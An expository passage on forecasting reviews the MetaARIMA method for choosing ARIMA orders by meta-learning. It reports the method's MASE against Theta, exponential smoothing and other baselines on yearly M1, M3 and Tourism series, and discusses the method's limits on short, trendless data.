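Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026), in *MetaARIMA*, borrow information about p, d and q instead of φ. They fitted every permitted ARIMA model to each series in the M4 competition and recorded which ones forecast the held-back values best. For yearly series there were 50 models, with p and q from 0 to 4 and d of 0 or 1. They then trained a learning algorithm to predict which models would rank in the best quarter for a series from 42 of its features, such as trend and autocorrelation.

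For a new series, MetaARIMA computes the same features and shortlists 25 models that are likely to do well but tend to make different errors. It fits them to a short stretch of recent observations, discards the half with the worse AICc scores, doubles the length of the stretch and repeats until one model remains. It estimates that model's coefficients from the new series alone.

The last stage looks poorly suited to short series. Under the published settings, the first stretch for yearly data would be four readings, which is too few to compute AICc even for an AR(1) model with a constant. The software presumably handles this case differently. The shortlist can also contain models with different values of d, whose AICc scores are not comparable.

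Cerqueira and colleagues tested the method on nine collections of series from earlier competitions, without retraining it. MetaARIMA had a lower average MASE than automatic ARIMA on seven. The three yearly collections are the closest to short non-seasonal data, with an average of 25 to 28 values per series:

| Yearly series | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic exponential smoothing | Automatic Theta | Naive | Always MA(1) |
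|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3.82 | 3.79 | 3.96 | 3.66 | 4.89 | 9.55 |
| M3 | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.70 | 2.61 | 3.17 | 7.56 |
| Tourism | 3.48 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.45 | 3.79 | 8.12 |

The Theta method, which is closely related to exponential smoothing with a trend, did best on all three datasets. MetaARIMA improved on automatic ARIMA by 1% on M3 and 4% on Tourism, but did slightly worse on M1. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that short series contain too little information to compute the features and compare the candidates, and that choosing among only 50 models leaves less room for improvement.

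These scores are little guide to how the methods perform on series that stay near a fixed level. An MA(1) forecast equals the mean from the second step on, and its very large errors show that most of these series moved far from their past average. On the monthly series, the plain mean had the worst average rank of all the ARIMA models tried. The learning algorithm was therefore trained mostly on data for which the mean is a bad forecast, and it may recommend differencing too readily for a series without a trend.

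Cerqueira and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist, but only on seasonal series. Accuracy improved up to about 30 candidates and then declined, probably because a longer list makes it more likely that a poor model will look good by chance. A forecaster with many short trendless series could retrain the method on those. But if the only sensible candidates are the mean and AR(1), there are hardly any settings to learn, and pooling the estimates of φ is simpler.
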